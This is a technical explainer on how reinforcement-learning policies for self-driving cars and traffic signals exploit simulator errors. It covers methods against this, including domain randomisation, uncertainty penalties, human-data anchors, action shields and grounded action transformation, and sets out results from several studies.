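Adding two seconds of lost time worsens the old plan's result by 1.4 s and the new plan's by 5.1 s. With four extra seconds, the new plan performs worse than the old one. Even without knowing the true lost time, the engineer can see that the improvement depends on it and that someone should measure it. The comparison has to include the old plan because almost any policy does worse when conditions get harder.

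Sisask and colleagues used this kind of test to check whether their Transformer had learned priority rules. They built 63 scenarios in which two cars approached a junction or roundabout and would collide if neither slowed down. One car was on the main road and the other faced a stop line. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenarios the car on the main road gave way. The team then hid the stop lines from the policy and reran the scenarios. The cars' behaviour changed in only one of the 63, so there is no evidence that the policy used the lines.

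Both cars were running the same network, and they had apparently learned to work out between themselves who should go first. A human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait. In CARLA, where other software drives the surrounding traffic, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake while another car was coming towards it. Both cars then braked, and neither did anything to resolve the situation. Two of the policy's 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it failed to give way at a four-way stop. Sisask and colleagues say one likely reason for their low scores is that the policy relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. *SPACeR* (2025) warns more generally that a policy trained by self-play to maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

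A simple test for this habit is to replace the other car with one that holds its speed whatever happens. Gigaflow's training includes something similar. Up to 5% of the cars occasionally cannot see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments. Other cars cannot tell which ones these are, so they have to leave room for mistakes. The policy does not learn from the erratic cars' own driving. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding human data for rules that are hard to write as a reward, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues did in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026).

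Physical details deserve the same treatment. In the Tartu team's early experiments, cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds, because nothing in the simulator limited the grip of their tyres. The team added a limit. Each car gets a coefficient of friction $\mu$ between 0.7 and 1.3, and whenever the policy requests a total acceleration above $\mu g$, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s², the simulator reduces it. A car that enters a bend too fast then runs wide. The highest speed at which a car can hold a bend of radius $r$ is

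$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu\, g\, r}$$

For a radius of 15 m, this gives 37 km/h with the lowest friction and 50 km/h with the highest. The policy doesn't receive the value of $\mu$, so it can't learn to drive exactly at the limit.

The team also multiplied every steering and acceleration command by factors, or gains, between 0.9 and 1.1 that were hidden from the policy. A command for 10 degrees of steering might produce anything from 9 to 11. Without this domain randomisation, the policies steered too much or too little in CARLA, where vehicles respond in a more complicated way, and made no meaningful progress. Gigaflow also varies these responses, but its policy receives the values. Hiding them forces the policy to correct its steering based on how the car responds.

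Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained new policies instead of rerunning the old ones. They allowed only accelerations and jerks within the range of aggressive human driving and kept everything else the same. With their best method of enforcing these limits, the share of cars reaching their goal fell from 98.7% to 96.9%, and the share colliding rose from 0.48% to 1.65%. They conclude that the original safety figures measured how permissive the simulator was. That is partly right, but the limits describe what people do and tolerate, and a real car could perform some of the forbidden manoeuvres. The increase in collisions therefore comes from ruling out both evasive manoeuvres that are physically impossible and some that are only unpleasant.

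Retraining a policy after tightening a loose limit in the simulator measures how much performance it loses when it can adapt to the change. Rerunning the existing policy under the tighter limit shows how much it depends on the loose one, but the policy may also do worse simply because the new conditions are unfamiliar. Both tests miss exploits of details that nobody thinks to change, and changing one detail at a time misses exploits that depend on two errors together.

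### Plotting the training score against a sealed test

To find out when a policy began to exploit its simulator, the engineer needs to test it throughout training, not just at the end. The engineer saves checkpoints and plots the training score alongside the score on a held-out test in a different simulator. If both improve, the policy is probably learning something useful. If the training score keeps improving while the test score gets worse, the policy may have started to exploit the simulator, and the checkpoints from around the time the test score began to worsen are the ones to examine.

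Real delay at the junction starts to rise once the cycle is shorter than 67 s. A second simulator with a lost time of 6 s would be closer to reality than the first, but still wrong. Its simulated delay would start to rise only below about 47 s, so it would not reveal the problem at cycles between about 47 s and 67 s.

How the gap between the two curves changes matters more than its size. If CARLA defines a red-light violation differently, Sisask and colleagues' policy would score badly there throughout training, and the gap would not be a sign of exploitation.

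The engineer should run all the checkpoints on the sealed test batch in one go, after training has finished. If the engineer picks a checkpoint by its score on that batch, the batch can no longer serve as a held-out test.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tracked Gigaflow's scores on all three outside benchmarks during training. Each score rose past the previous best result and then levelled off. Many difficult skills, such as merging several lanes into one, became reliable only after 90 million to 1.6 billion km. This is encouraging, but a plateau could mean either that the policy has reached the highest score the benchmark's faults allow, or that with further training the policy is learning behaviour that works only in its own simulator.

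Averages also hide rare exploits. If a policy drives round a stop line once in every 500 trips, its average test score will barely change, although one such trip on a real road could kill someone. Only a separate count of such events would show the exploit.

For simulators learned from data, it is useful to plot a third curve showing how far the policy has moved from the recordings. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, the rebuilt simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately but were useless for training policies. In the learned simulators, the failed policies produced states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original developers' policy. Only 12.8% of the speed commands used in training were close to one in the recordings. An engineer can calculate such distances without a second simulator. A large distance doesn't prove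 that the policy is exploiting the simulator, but it means that the simulator's accuracy on the recordings is no longer a reason to trust the policy's score.

### A shortcut in simulated camera images

Some exploits produce behaviour that looks entirely correct. The company comma.ai found one while training a policy for openpilot, its open-source driver assistance system. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that receives camera images and outputs how sharply to turn and how much to accelerate. To learn to recover from its mistakes, such a policy needs images of the road as it looks when the car has drifted from the human driver's path.

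Their first simulator creates these views by *reprojection*. It estimates the distance to everything in a recorded image, then redraws the scene as it would look from a slightly different position. A second model is given the path the human driver took next and computes how the car should return to a sensible path. The policy learns to copy that action, and its training score is how closely it matches it, with no reward involved.

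Redrawn images contain artefacts because the distance estimates have errors and the simulator has to invent whatever was hidden in the original view. Reflections and headlights also look wrong. These artefacts get worse the further the car has moved, so the team usually kept displacements below 4 m. The artefacts also correlate with the displacement itself, and the policy learned to infer the correct action from them. For example, if a certain kind of smear appears whenever the car is half a metre too far left, the policy can learn to steer right when it sees that smear. The smears don't appear on a real road, so a policy that depends on them loses the cue it used for steering.

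A policy that steers in response to the artefacts of a displaced view looks excellent at lane keeping in the simulator, so watching the rollouts would not reveal the problem. An engineer could expose it by changing one detail, for example by adding those artefacts to an image from a car in the correct position. If the policy steers, it is responding to the artefacts.

Goff and colleagues' remedy limits how much information can reach the part of the policy that makes the decisions. One network, the feature extractor, turns each image into a set of numbers, and a second network uses those numbers to choose the action. During training, the team adds random noise to the numbers. The number of bits that one of them can then carry is

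$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \text{SNR})$$

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. With an SNR of 3, each number carries one bit. The team limited the whole output to roughly 700 bits. For comparison, an uncompressed colour image of 128 by 256 pixels, the size their world model uses, takes up about 786,000 bits. The feature extractor learns to predict things such as lane lines, road edges and the car ahead, so with so little room it should keep those and drop the fine texture of the artefacts. The limit cannot tell a useful detail from an artefact, however, and could remove both.

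The team also trained a policy in a world model, which avoids the reprojection artefacts but has other faults. When they commanded a sideways shift of half a metre, the generated video showed a smaller one. The world model also has access to the end of the recording, and in one example it turned a traffic light green to match that ending.

They tested three policies in MetaDrive, a simulator that none of them had trained in. The first had learned only by imitating recordings, which the team calls off-policy training. The tests covered steering but not speed:

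| Policy | Settled into the lane | Completed the lane change | Error on recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Reprojective simulator | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

Ranking the policies by their error on recorded drives nearly reverses the order. The off-policy network came closest to the recorded driving, but it was by far the worst at steering a simulated car and the only policy that couldn't stay in its lane. The error on recorded drives is an open-loop measure, so the policy never has to recover from its own mistakes.

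MetaDrive draws its own scenes and has no reprojection artefacts, so the old shortcut would not have worked there. The results are good evidence that the two simulator-trained policies used the road to steer, at least in these tests. With only 24 scenarios, a perfect result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%. The contribution of the 700-bit limit is also unclear, because Goff and colleagues do not compare these policies with one trained without it.

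Over about two months, a group of 500 users then made 47,047 trips in real cars with the policy from the reprojective simulator and 40,026 with the one from the world model. The policy controlled only the steering, while a conventional cruise control system handled the speed. Drivers had the system switched on for 27.6% of the time with the first policy and 29.9% with the second, or 48.1% and 52.5% of the distance. These figures show that people found both policies useful enough to keep using them, but they don't measure safety. A policy that needed a correction every ten minutes could still be switched on for half the distance, because the driver has to supervise the system and can correct a dangerous mistake before it leads to a crash.

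## Limiting exploitation during training

An engineer who finds that a policy relies on an incorrect value for lost time can measure the correct value and update the simulator. Training also needs protection against errors that nobody has found. The engineer can vary the simulator, penalise actions with uncertain outcomes, keep the policy close to human behaviour, forbid some actions, or stop training early. These methods make the simulator's errors harder for the policy to exploit but do not correct them.

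### Training on many versions of the simulator

In domain randomisation, the training program draws new simulator parameters $\xi$ for each rollout from a distribution $p(\xi)$ that the engineer has chosen. Training then maximises the average return over all these versions:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta, \xi)\big]$$

Suppose the engineer at the example junction distrusts the lost time of 2 s and trains on lost times of 2, 6, 10 and 14 s in equal shares. The cycle with the lowest average delay is then about 70 s. On the real road, where the lost time is 10 s, this cycle causes a delay of 28.0 s, almost the same as the best possible 27.9 s. If the lost time had really been 2 s, the extra caution would have increased the delay to 19.6 s, compared with 12.7 s for the 27-second cycle.

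A fixed cycle has to suit every version of the simulator. A network that receives traffic data can do better, because it can infer roughly which version it is in from how quickly a queue starts moving. The Tartu team's hidden steering gains worked the same way.

The method depends on the range of values tried. If the engineer tries only 2, 4 and 6 s, the best cycle is about 38 s, and real delay rises to 63 s, more than twice the delay under the old plan. All three values are too low, so averaging over them can't correct the error. Leaving a parameter out of the randomisation has the same effect. In tests with changed driving behaviour, Al Rafi and colleagues randomised the time gap between vehicles, the minimum distance, acceleration, braking and vehicle length, but not the start-up delay, although drivers in the simulator that stood in for the road started 0.25 to 0.75 s late.

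### Penalising uncertain predictions

Averaging ignores how much the versions disagree about an action. *Pessimistic* methods subtract a penalty for that disagreement from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the simulated reward, $u$ is its uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, an action with a simulated reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 3 gets a penalised score of 7, so it loses to an action with a reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5, which gets 7.5. If $\lambda$ is below 0.8, the first action wins.

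The approach goes back to two papers about policies trained in simulators learned from a fixed set of data. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses a penalty of this form. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) ends the rollout with a large negative reward when the policy enters a situation that the data don't cover. If the penalty at every step is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's error at that step, the penalised score can't be higher than the real return. Nobody knows the size of the error, so engineers estimate it, commonly by training an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and measuring how far their predictions differ.

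A rule-based simulator makes only one prediction, but an engineer can run it with several parameter values. With lost times of 2, 4 and 6 s, the new 27-second plan has delays of 12.7, 17.8 and 31.8 s, which average 20.8 s with a standard deviation of 8.1 s. The old 90-second plan averages 24.6 s with a standard deviation of 1.2 s. The new plan has the lower average, but with $\lambda = 1$ its penalised delay is 28.8 s, compared with 25.8 s for the old plan. The old plan is therefore correctly chosen, even though none of the three simulator versions has the right lost time.

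Choosing the best of all plans is harder than comparing these two. Training that minimises the penalised delay over every possible cycle length gives a cycle of about 44 s, with a real delay of 38 s. This delay is much better than the 63 s from averaging over the same three versions, but still worse than the old plan's 29.7 s. The spread between the versions shows how much the lost time matters, but not that all three values for it are too low.

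If all the models in an ensemble share an error, they agree and the penalty almost disappears. One of the four actions compared earlier had a true reward of −12, but the simulator scored it −7. Suppose five networks learn from that simulator's output and predict −7.1, −7.0, −7.0, −7.0 and −6.9. Their standard deviation is 0.06, so with $\lambda = 1$ the penalised reward is −7.06. This worst action still scores higher than the best one, whose true reward is −8. Fifty more networks trained on the same output would agree just as closely. Raising $\lambda$ to about 16 would put the bad action below −8, but a harmless disagreement of 0.5 would then lower any other action's reward by eight points.

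Agreement between the models is therefore useful evidence only if they could have made different mistakes, for example because their data came from junctions with different signal plans. Dann and colleagues' more recent method targets the shared error itself, but it needs real data from the situations where policies exploit that error.

### Anchoring the policy to human driving

In self-play, the reward often doesn't specify how to drive. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, as long as all the other copies of the policy have adapted to it. Developers can add reward terms until the driving looks normal, but this takes a lot of work. Cornelisse and colleagues tried using a small amount of human data instead.

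They first trained a network $\tau$ to imitate recorded human driving, then froze it. This network is the anchor. A new policy $\pi_\theta$ then learned from scratch by self-play, using PPO with an extra penalty for departing from the anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \rho_{\pi_\theta}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\Big]$$

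Training minimises this loss. The average runs over the observations $o$ that the policy itself encounters, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how badly the policy's probabilities match the anchor's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \tau(a)\,\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Suppose the anchor waits at a narrow gap 80% of the time and goes 20% of the time. A policy that waits half the time and goes half the time has a divergence of 0.19. A policy that goes 95% of the time has a divergence of 1.91, about ten times as much.

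The self-play ran in PufferDrive, using nine-second scenes from Waymo's public driving data with up to 32 road users. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Each policy trained on 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. In the tests that followed, a policy drove one car in each of 10,000 held-out scenes, while all other road users replayed their recorded movements.

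| Human driving data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data reduced them only slightly further. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving had at-fault collisions in 1.6% of the scenes. The crashes that remained with an anchor were also milder. Only 2.0% of at-fault collisions involved a change in speed above 15 mph (24 km/h), the level at which the risk of serious injury rises sharply, compared with 23.3% without an anchor.

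Part of the improvement seems to come from driving more slowly. Policies without an anchor finished their episodes in 3.8 s on average, and anchored ones took 6.4 s. Reaching the goal sooner earns more discounted reward, so self-play produces policies that drive faster than people do.

Anchored policies also left the road about twice as often. At-fault collisions and off-road events together came to 2.7% without human data and 2.1% with 30 minutes of it, a difference that could be chance given the reported margins of error. The evidence that anchoring reduces collisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves safety overall.

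Recorded road users are also a limited substitute for people because they can't respond to the policy. Collisions that were not the policy's fault rose from 0.6% of scenes to 2.5% with ten minutes of data and 1.3% with thirty, probably because recorded cars drove into the policy's car when it was slower than the original. Policies trained directly against such recordings had at-fault collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes with recorded traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2% when copies of the policy drove the surrounding cars. A very low rate against recordings may therefore partly mean that a policy has learned to deal with traffic that never reacts.

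In the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues didn't test any policy on a road, and they leave open how far the results would apply to real driving. They also don't know how strongly the results depend on the quality of the anchor.

An anchor policy can help even if it was trained on driving in a different city. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation policy on driving in Boston, then adapted it to Singapore by self-play on Singapore's map. The Boston policy was both the starting point and the anchor. The share of simulated cars that reached their goal rose from 42% to between 87 and 94%, depending on the checkpoint. The Waymo realism score, measured against human driving in Singapore, rose from 0.680 to between 0.757 and 0.770.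 Cars drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, so the anchor, at the weight they used ($\lambda = 0.08$), evidently still allowed the policy to learn to drive on the other side of the road.

Agents trained from scratch by self-play on the same map reached the goal almost every time but drove less like people. These agents had neither the human starting point nor the anchor, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. All of the work was in simulation, which left out perception and most vehicle physics.

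Anchoring protects best against exploits that no human driver would think of. It does little against an exploit that looks like ordinary driving, such as cutting a corner slightly where the simulator is lenient about the road edge. The formula also penalises a policy more for neglecting what people do than for doing something they never do. If a policy puts 25% of its probability on an action the anchor never takes and scales down all the others by the same factor, the divergence is only 0.29. In situations that the 30 minutes didn't contain, the anchor's probabilities are also guesses.

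For traffic signals, the existing plan can serve as the anchor. It would keep the policy near the conditions in which the engineer checked the simulator, but would give up some possible improvement. At the example junction that loss is small, since even the best cycle saves only 1.8 s per vehicle.

### Restricting the allowed actions

The engineer can also forbid actions outright. A *shield* is a program between the policy and the equipment that removes forbidden actions and picks the best of the rest:

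$$a = \arg\max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}(s)} Q(s, a')$$

$Q(s,a')$ is the policy's estimate of the return from action $a'$, and $\mathcal{A}(s)$ is the set of actions allowed in state $s$. Without a shield, the controller may ignore a forbidden request and hold the current phase, which can be worse than the action the policy ranks second.

Real signal controllers have many such rules, including minimum green times and fixed phase sequences. Al Rafi and colleagues trained policies in a simulator that allowed any phase to follow any other, then applied the rules used in Tempe and Bullhead City, Arizona. Some versions of these rules prohibited about 43% of the possible phase changes. Training on randomly drawn rule tables helped, and combining it with a shield worked best.

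A shield enforces its rules however wrong the simulator is, but someone has to know which actions to forbid. If the engineer at the example junction sets a minimum cycle of 60 s, training will settle at that limit, because simulated delay keeps falling as the cycle shortens to 60 s. Real delay will be 28.3 s, slightly less than under the old plan. With a minimum of 40 s, training will again settle at the limit, but real delay will be 49.4 s. An engineer who trusts the simulator's value for lost time has no obvious reason to prefer 60 s to 40 s. A policy that is constantly at a limit is a useful warning that the limit, rather than the traffic, is determining what the policy does.

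### Stopping before the score peaks

If exploitation comes late in training, the engineer can keep an earlier checkpoint. Instead of the final weights, the engineer uses those from the training step with the best score $\psi_{\text{sel}}$ on a separate selection test:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t\; \psi_{\text{sel}}(\pi_{\theta_t})$$

The selection test has to not contain the error that the policy exploits. With a lost time of 6 s, for example, the second simulator would stop training at about 47 s, where real delay is about 34 s. This avoids a jam but leaves drivers worse off than before.

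Wang and colleagues save checkpoints throughout training and let the user choose between reaching more goals and driving more like people. Among the checkpoints with the best trade-offs, success rate varies by 7 percentage points and realism by only 0.012 points, so they suggest that a user without human recordings from the new city can take the checkpoint with the highest success rate. That seems reasonable for their task, but as a general rule it would defeat the purpose of stopping early, because exploiting the simulator also produces high simulated scores.

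Stopping early can also prevent a policy from learning skills that take a long time to develop. Some of Gigaflow's difficult manoeuvres became reliable only after more than a billion simulated kilometres. A policy can learn such a manoeuvre and an exploit during the same period of training, in which case no checkpoint has the manoeuvre without the exploit.

### Eighteen methods on the same traffic signals

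Most of these methods were introduced with evidence from a single task, which their developers chose. *Sim2Signal*, by Al Rafi and colleagues, is useful because it compares 18 methods under the same conditions. It covers ten road networks in Tempe, Bullhead City, Cologne, Ingolstadt and Hangzhou, each with one to 16 signals. The team trained in one simulator, CityFlow, and used another, SUMO, to stand in for the real road. They first adjusted the vehicles until average travel times in the two simulators agreed to within 20 s. They then introduced 33 mismatches, mostly one at a time, and tested each method with two learned signal controllers, DQN and PressLight.

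The delay between requesting a phase and the lights changing was the most damaging mismatch, and also the easiest to compensate for. Suppose 15 cars are waiting on the side road, and the two requests already pending will give them green for the next 20 s. About ten will leave, so the policy should plan for five. Delayed-Q makes this calculation with a learned model of the traffic. It removed most of the loss caused by the delay, even with delays of up to 60 s, although it assumed 20 s. A variant that trained with the delay but acted on the current queue, without predicting the queue at the moment the light would change, recovered little.

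Faulty measurements gave less consistent results. The following figures are the median number of seconds by which the average trip took longer in SUMO than in CityFlow. They are calculated from the appendix for the DQN controller, each over 40 combinations of network and severity.

| Fault | No countermeasure | Domain randomisation | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy counts | 102 | 60 | 30 |
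| Detectors cover only a short stretch | 322 | 103 | 54 |
| Failed detectors | 69 | 265 | 138 |
| All three together | 252 | 65 | 74 |

Reconstruction uses a network that estimates the true measurements from the faulty ones and passes them to the policy. It clearly beat domain randomisation, which only trains the policy on faulty data, for noisy counts and short detection zones, but the advantage disappeared when the faults were combined. The results for individual faults fit the benchmark's main conclusion that estimating what has changed generally works better than making the policy insensitive to it.

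With failed detectors alone, both methods made things worse. In 17 of the 40 cases, all six methods tested did worse than no countermeasure. At a junction in Cologne with half the detectors likely to fail, trips took longer than in CityFlow, by 60 s without a countermeasure and by 171 s with the best one. A failed detector looks like an empty lane, so there may be too little information left to reconstruct the queue.

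Some of this may be luck. The simulation draws a new set of failed detectors for each episode, and the untreated policy ran only once per setting. At four of the five single junctions, its results were identical at failure probabilities of 5% and 20%, presumably because the same detectors had failed both times. But the figures for the countermeasures come from their five best checkpoints in SUMO, which should have favoured them.

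Detector failure doesn't affect a signal plan that uses no detectors. At the single junction in Bullhead City, with a failure probability of 50%, the average trip took 2,499 s under the untreated policy, 284 s under the best treated one, and 183 s under a plain timetable that gave each phase 30 s. A road authority whose detectors often fail may do better to switch to a timetable than to train a more robust policy.

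When the drivers' behaviour changed, as in rain or snow, estimating the new driving parameters worked about as well as randomising them. Grounded action transformation, which alters simulated actions to reproduce real movements, barely helped in its basic form. In the least congested networks, any method could help only a little and could make the results worse. At the single junction in Ingolstadt, slightly noisy counts added 9 s per trip without a countermeasure and 78 s with domain randomisation.

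The team had to invent its own methods for the mismatches in the reward, and only one of them improved on the untreated policy. That method estimates the hidden weights of the real objective. It also keeps the original policy as a candidate and deploys whichever candidate does best in SUMO, so by design it can't do worse than the original.

One of these objectives, meant to measure fairness, was open to reward hacking. It compared how many vehicles from each approach had passed through the junction. In gridlock, no vehicles get through from any approach, so the difference is close to zero, and a policy that jammed the junction scored better than a fair one. Al Rafi and colleagues noticed this and added a penalty for waiting.

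The safety objective seems to have a similar flaw, because it penalises queues and near-collisions but not waiting time. At the Cologne junction, a PressLight controller trained directly on this objective in SUMO let 1,001 vehicles through in an hour, with an average trip of 371 s. The untreated policy let 1,995 through, with an average trip of 57 s. The policy trained for safety caused fewer near-collisions, but the main reason seems to be that it let half as many vehicles through. The benchmark uses this policy as its reference for the best achievable result, so coming close to it isn't necessarily desirable.

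For each of the observation, delay and phase-change mismatches, the same method worked best with both DQN and PressLight, which suggests that those findings don't depend on one controller. Small differences between methods deserve little weight, because every value in the main comparison comes from a single training run. The comparison also shows the best method for each case, chosen after the results were known, which overstates how well the methods perform.

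No policy in *Sim2Signal* controlled a real junction. The methods could use up to 100 one-hour episodes in SUMO, which on a real road would mean up to 100 hours of unfinished policies controlling the traffic lights. The benchmark is also better evidence about robustness than about exploitation. The researchers chose starting policies that performed alike in CityFlow and SUMO, and changed SUMO only afterwards, so this selection would probably have excluded a policy that already depended on an error in CityFlow.

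## Correcting the simulator with data from real roads

Updating a simulator setting works only if the engineer knows which setting is wrong. Often, road records show that real queues clear more slowly than simulated ones but don't show why, or the simulator has no setting for the cause. The engineer can still correct the simulator's predictions, search for errors that a policy could exploit, or combine a few real runs with many simulated ones. All three methods need data from real traffic, and the policy in use determines which data can be collected.

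### Changing the action to get the right outcome

*Grounded action transformation* (GAT), a method from robotics, leaves the simulator alone and changes the actions that reach it. Imagine a policy that decides how many seconds of green a side road gets. Twelve cars are waiting, and the policy requests 15 s. Real traffic at the example junction loses 5 s per phase, so five cars cross in the remaining 10 s and seven stay behind. Simulated traffic loses only 1 s, so seven cross and five stay behind. GAT corrects the difference in four steps:

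1. Train a *forward model* $f$ on records of real traffic. It predicts the next state from the current state and the action, $\hat s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. For twelve cars and 15 s of green, it predicts that seven cars will remain.
2. Train an *inverse model* $h$ on simulated traffic. It predicts which action leads from one state to another, $\hat a_t = h(s_t, \hat s_{t+1})$. To leave seven of twelve cars behind, the simulated junction needs 11 s of green.
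3. When the policy requests 15 s, run the simulator with 11 s, the *grounded action*.
4. Continue training as if the requested 15 s had left seven cars behind.

This teaches the policy what its requests would achieve on the road, where the signals carry them out unchanged. It works even if nobody knows that lost time causes the difference between the simulator and the road.

One substitution can't correct everything, however. If the other street gets whatever green is left over, shortening the side road's green by 4 s lengthens the other street's by 4 s, which makes the other street's simulated queue too short. Policies that pick a phase every few seconds are even harder to correct this way. If a real green clears two cars and a simulated one clears four, there may be no available phase that clears exactly two. This may be one reason basic GAT barely helped in *Sim2Signal*.

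The forward model also becomes unreliable when training produces queues that the road records don't contain. Da, Mei and colleagues (2023) address this with the UGAT method in *Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control*. Its action model also outputs an uncertainty. The simulator executes the grounded action if this uncertainty is below a threshold, and the original action otherwise. The threshold is the average uncertainty over recent training, so after values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7 it would be 0.3.

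This rule prevents some bad substitutions, but its threshold is relative, so predictions with below-average uncertainty pass even if every prediction is poor. When the rule rejects a substitution, the policy returns to the uncorrected simulator. This happens where road data are missing, so the policy can still exploit the simulator's errors there. A pessimistic method would penalise the policy instead.

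Da and colleagues report that UGAT significantly improved "real-world" performance, but they trained the policies in one simulator, CityFlow, and tested them in another, SUMO, with slower vehicles. The two extensions of GAT described next were also tested in simulation, so none of these results comes from an actual road.

### Adding knowledge of the weather and of neighbouring junctions

Road records rarely contain much snow, but language models are trained on text that describes it. *Prompt to Transfer* (Da, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents PromptGAT, which gives GPT-4 the weather, the type of road and the number of vehicles in a lane. GPT-4 then estimates acceleration, normal braking, emergency braking and start-up delay, and the forward model uses these estimates as extra inputs.

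The policies averaged 111 s per trip in CityFlow. In SUMO, the average trips were longer:

| Conditions in SUMO | No correction | Basic GAT | PromptGAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-loaded vehicles | 159 s | 156 s | 155 s |
| Heavier-loaded vehicles | 177 s | 181 s | 174 s |
| Rain | 206 s | 214 s | 198 s |
| Snow | 332 s | 319 s | 310 s |

PromptGAT closed only 4 to 10% of the gap, and basic GAT widened it in two of the four cases. The differences in the averages could be due to chance, since the results without correction had a standard deviation of 55 to 109 s over five runs. PromptGAT's standard deviation was 6 to 23 s. If more runs confirm this smaller spread, PromptGAT's main benefit is that an engineer who trains a single policy is less likely to get a very bad one.

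GPT-4's estimates followed the same pattern as the SUMO settings, with snow worse than rain. But the researchers chose those settings themselves, so this shows only that two guesses about snow agree. They also seem to have trained each policy with data from the same conditions they tested it in. The results therefore don't show whether GPT-4 can replace data on weather that nobody has recorded, which is the most attractive use of the method.

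In a network of junctions, the next queue at one junction depends on the signals at the others. In *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control*, Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025) first tried a single pair of models for the whole network. On a grid of 16 junctions, this never improved on the uncorrected policy. Separate models for each junction did better but left out the effects of neighbouring junctions. Their method, JL-GAT, keeps the separate models and adds the queues and requested phases of nearby junctions as inputs.

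The grounded action for junction A assumes that junction B will take the action B's policy requested. If the training program replaces both junctions' actions at once, neither replacement fits what the other junction does. One remedy is to ground only non-adjacent junctions at a time, alternating between groups. Another is to ground each junction at random, with a probability of one divided by the number of junctions.

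Tests with three junctions in simulated rain support this explanation. Trips averaged 261 s when each action was grounded with a probability of 0.2, compared with 282 s at 0.5 and 298 s at 0.8. Two neighbouring junctions are grounded together 4% of the time at 0.2 and 64% at 0.8. But at 0.2, four fifths of the actions run without correction, so part of the improvement may come from the variety that the substitutions add, as in domain randomisation, rather than from greater accuracy.

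Random grounding at the recommended probability shortened trips as follows:

| Network and weather in SUMO | No correction | Separate models | JL-GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 junctions, rain | 310 s | 277 s | 263 s |
| 3 junctions, snow | 473 s | 463 s | 456 s |
| 16 junctions, rain | 486 s | 477 s | 467 s |
| 16 junctions, snow | 593 s | 573 s | 566 s |

The comparison with the uncorrected policy is too favourable to GAT. Turnau and colleagues chose the uncorrected policy by its score in CityFlow, but for the GAT methods they reported the best stage of each training run as measured in SUMO. Choosing a stage this way on a real road would require testing every stage in live traffic. JL-GAT and the separate models were both selected this way, so the 7 to 14 s difference between them is better evidence that information about neighbours helps. Adding UGAT's uncertainty rule saved another 2 to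 3 s with three junctions, which is less than the spread between trials.

### Searching for the errors a policy could exploit

These methods learn from whatever road data they get. Dann and colleagues instead choose the data that will expose the simulator's most harmful errors. They describe simulator learning as a game:

$$\min_{\hat M}\; \max_{\pi}\; \big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\big|$$

$V_\pi(M)$ is the policy's return in reality and $V_\pi(\hat M)$ is its return in the simulator. One player looks for the policy with the largest gap between the two returns, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that gap. If the largest gap is small, the simulator may still predict many details badly, but no policy can gain much from its errors.

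The first player's task looks impossible, since it seems to require the real return of every policy. The paper replaces it with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, called the *Error-MDP*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a formal description of states, actions, rewards and how one state leads to the next. The Error-MDP has the same states and actions as the real system and also its real transitions, but the reward for each action is the simulator's error at that step:

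$$r_{\text{err}}(s,a) = W_1\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\, \hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$$

$W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance by which one would have to shift the predicted outcomes to match the real ones. If the simulator always predicts five remaining cars and seven remain, it is two cars. A policy that maximises this reward looks for situations in which the simulator keeps being wrong. For the worst policy, the gap in return satisfies

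$$\max_\pi \big|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\big| \;\le\; \gamma L \,\max_\pi V_\pi(M_{\text{err}})$$

where $V_\pi(M_{\text{err}})$ is the discounted sum of these errors and $L$ limits how much the expected return can change when the state changes by one unit.

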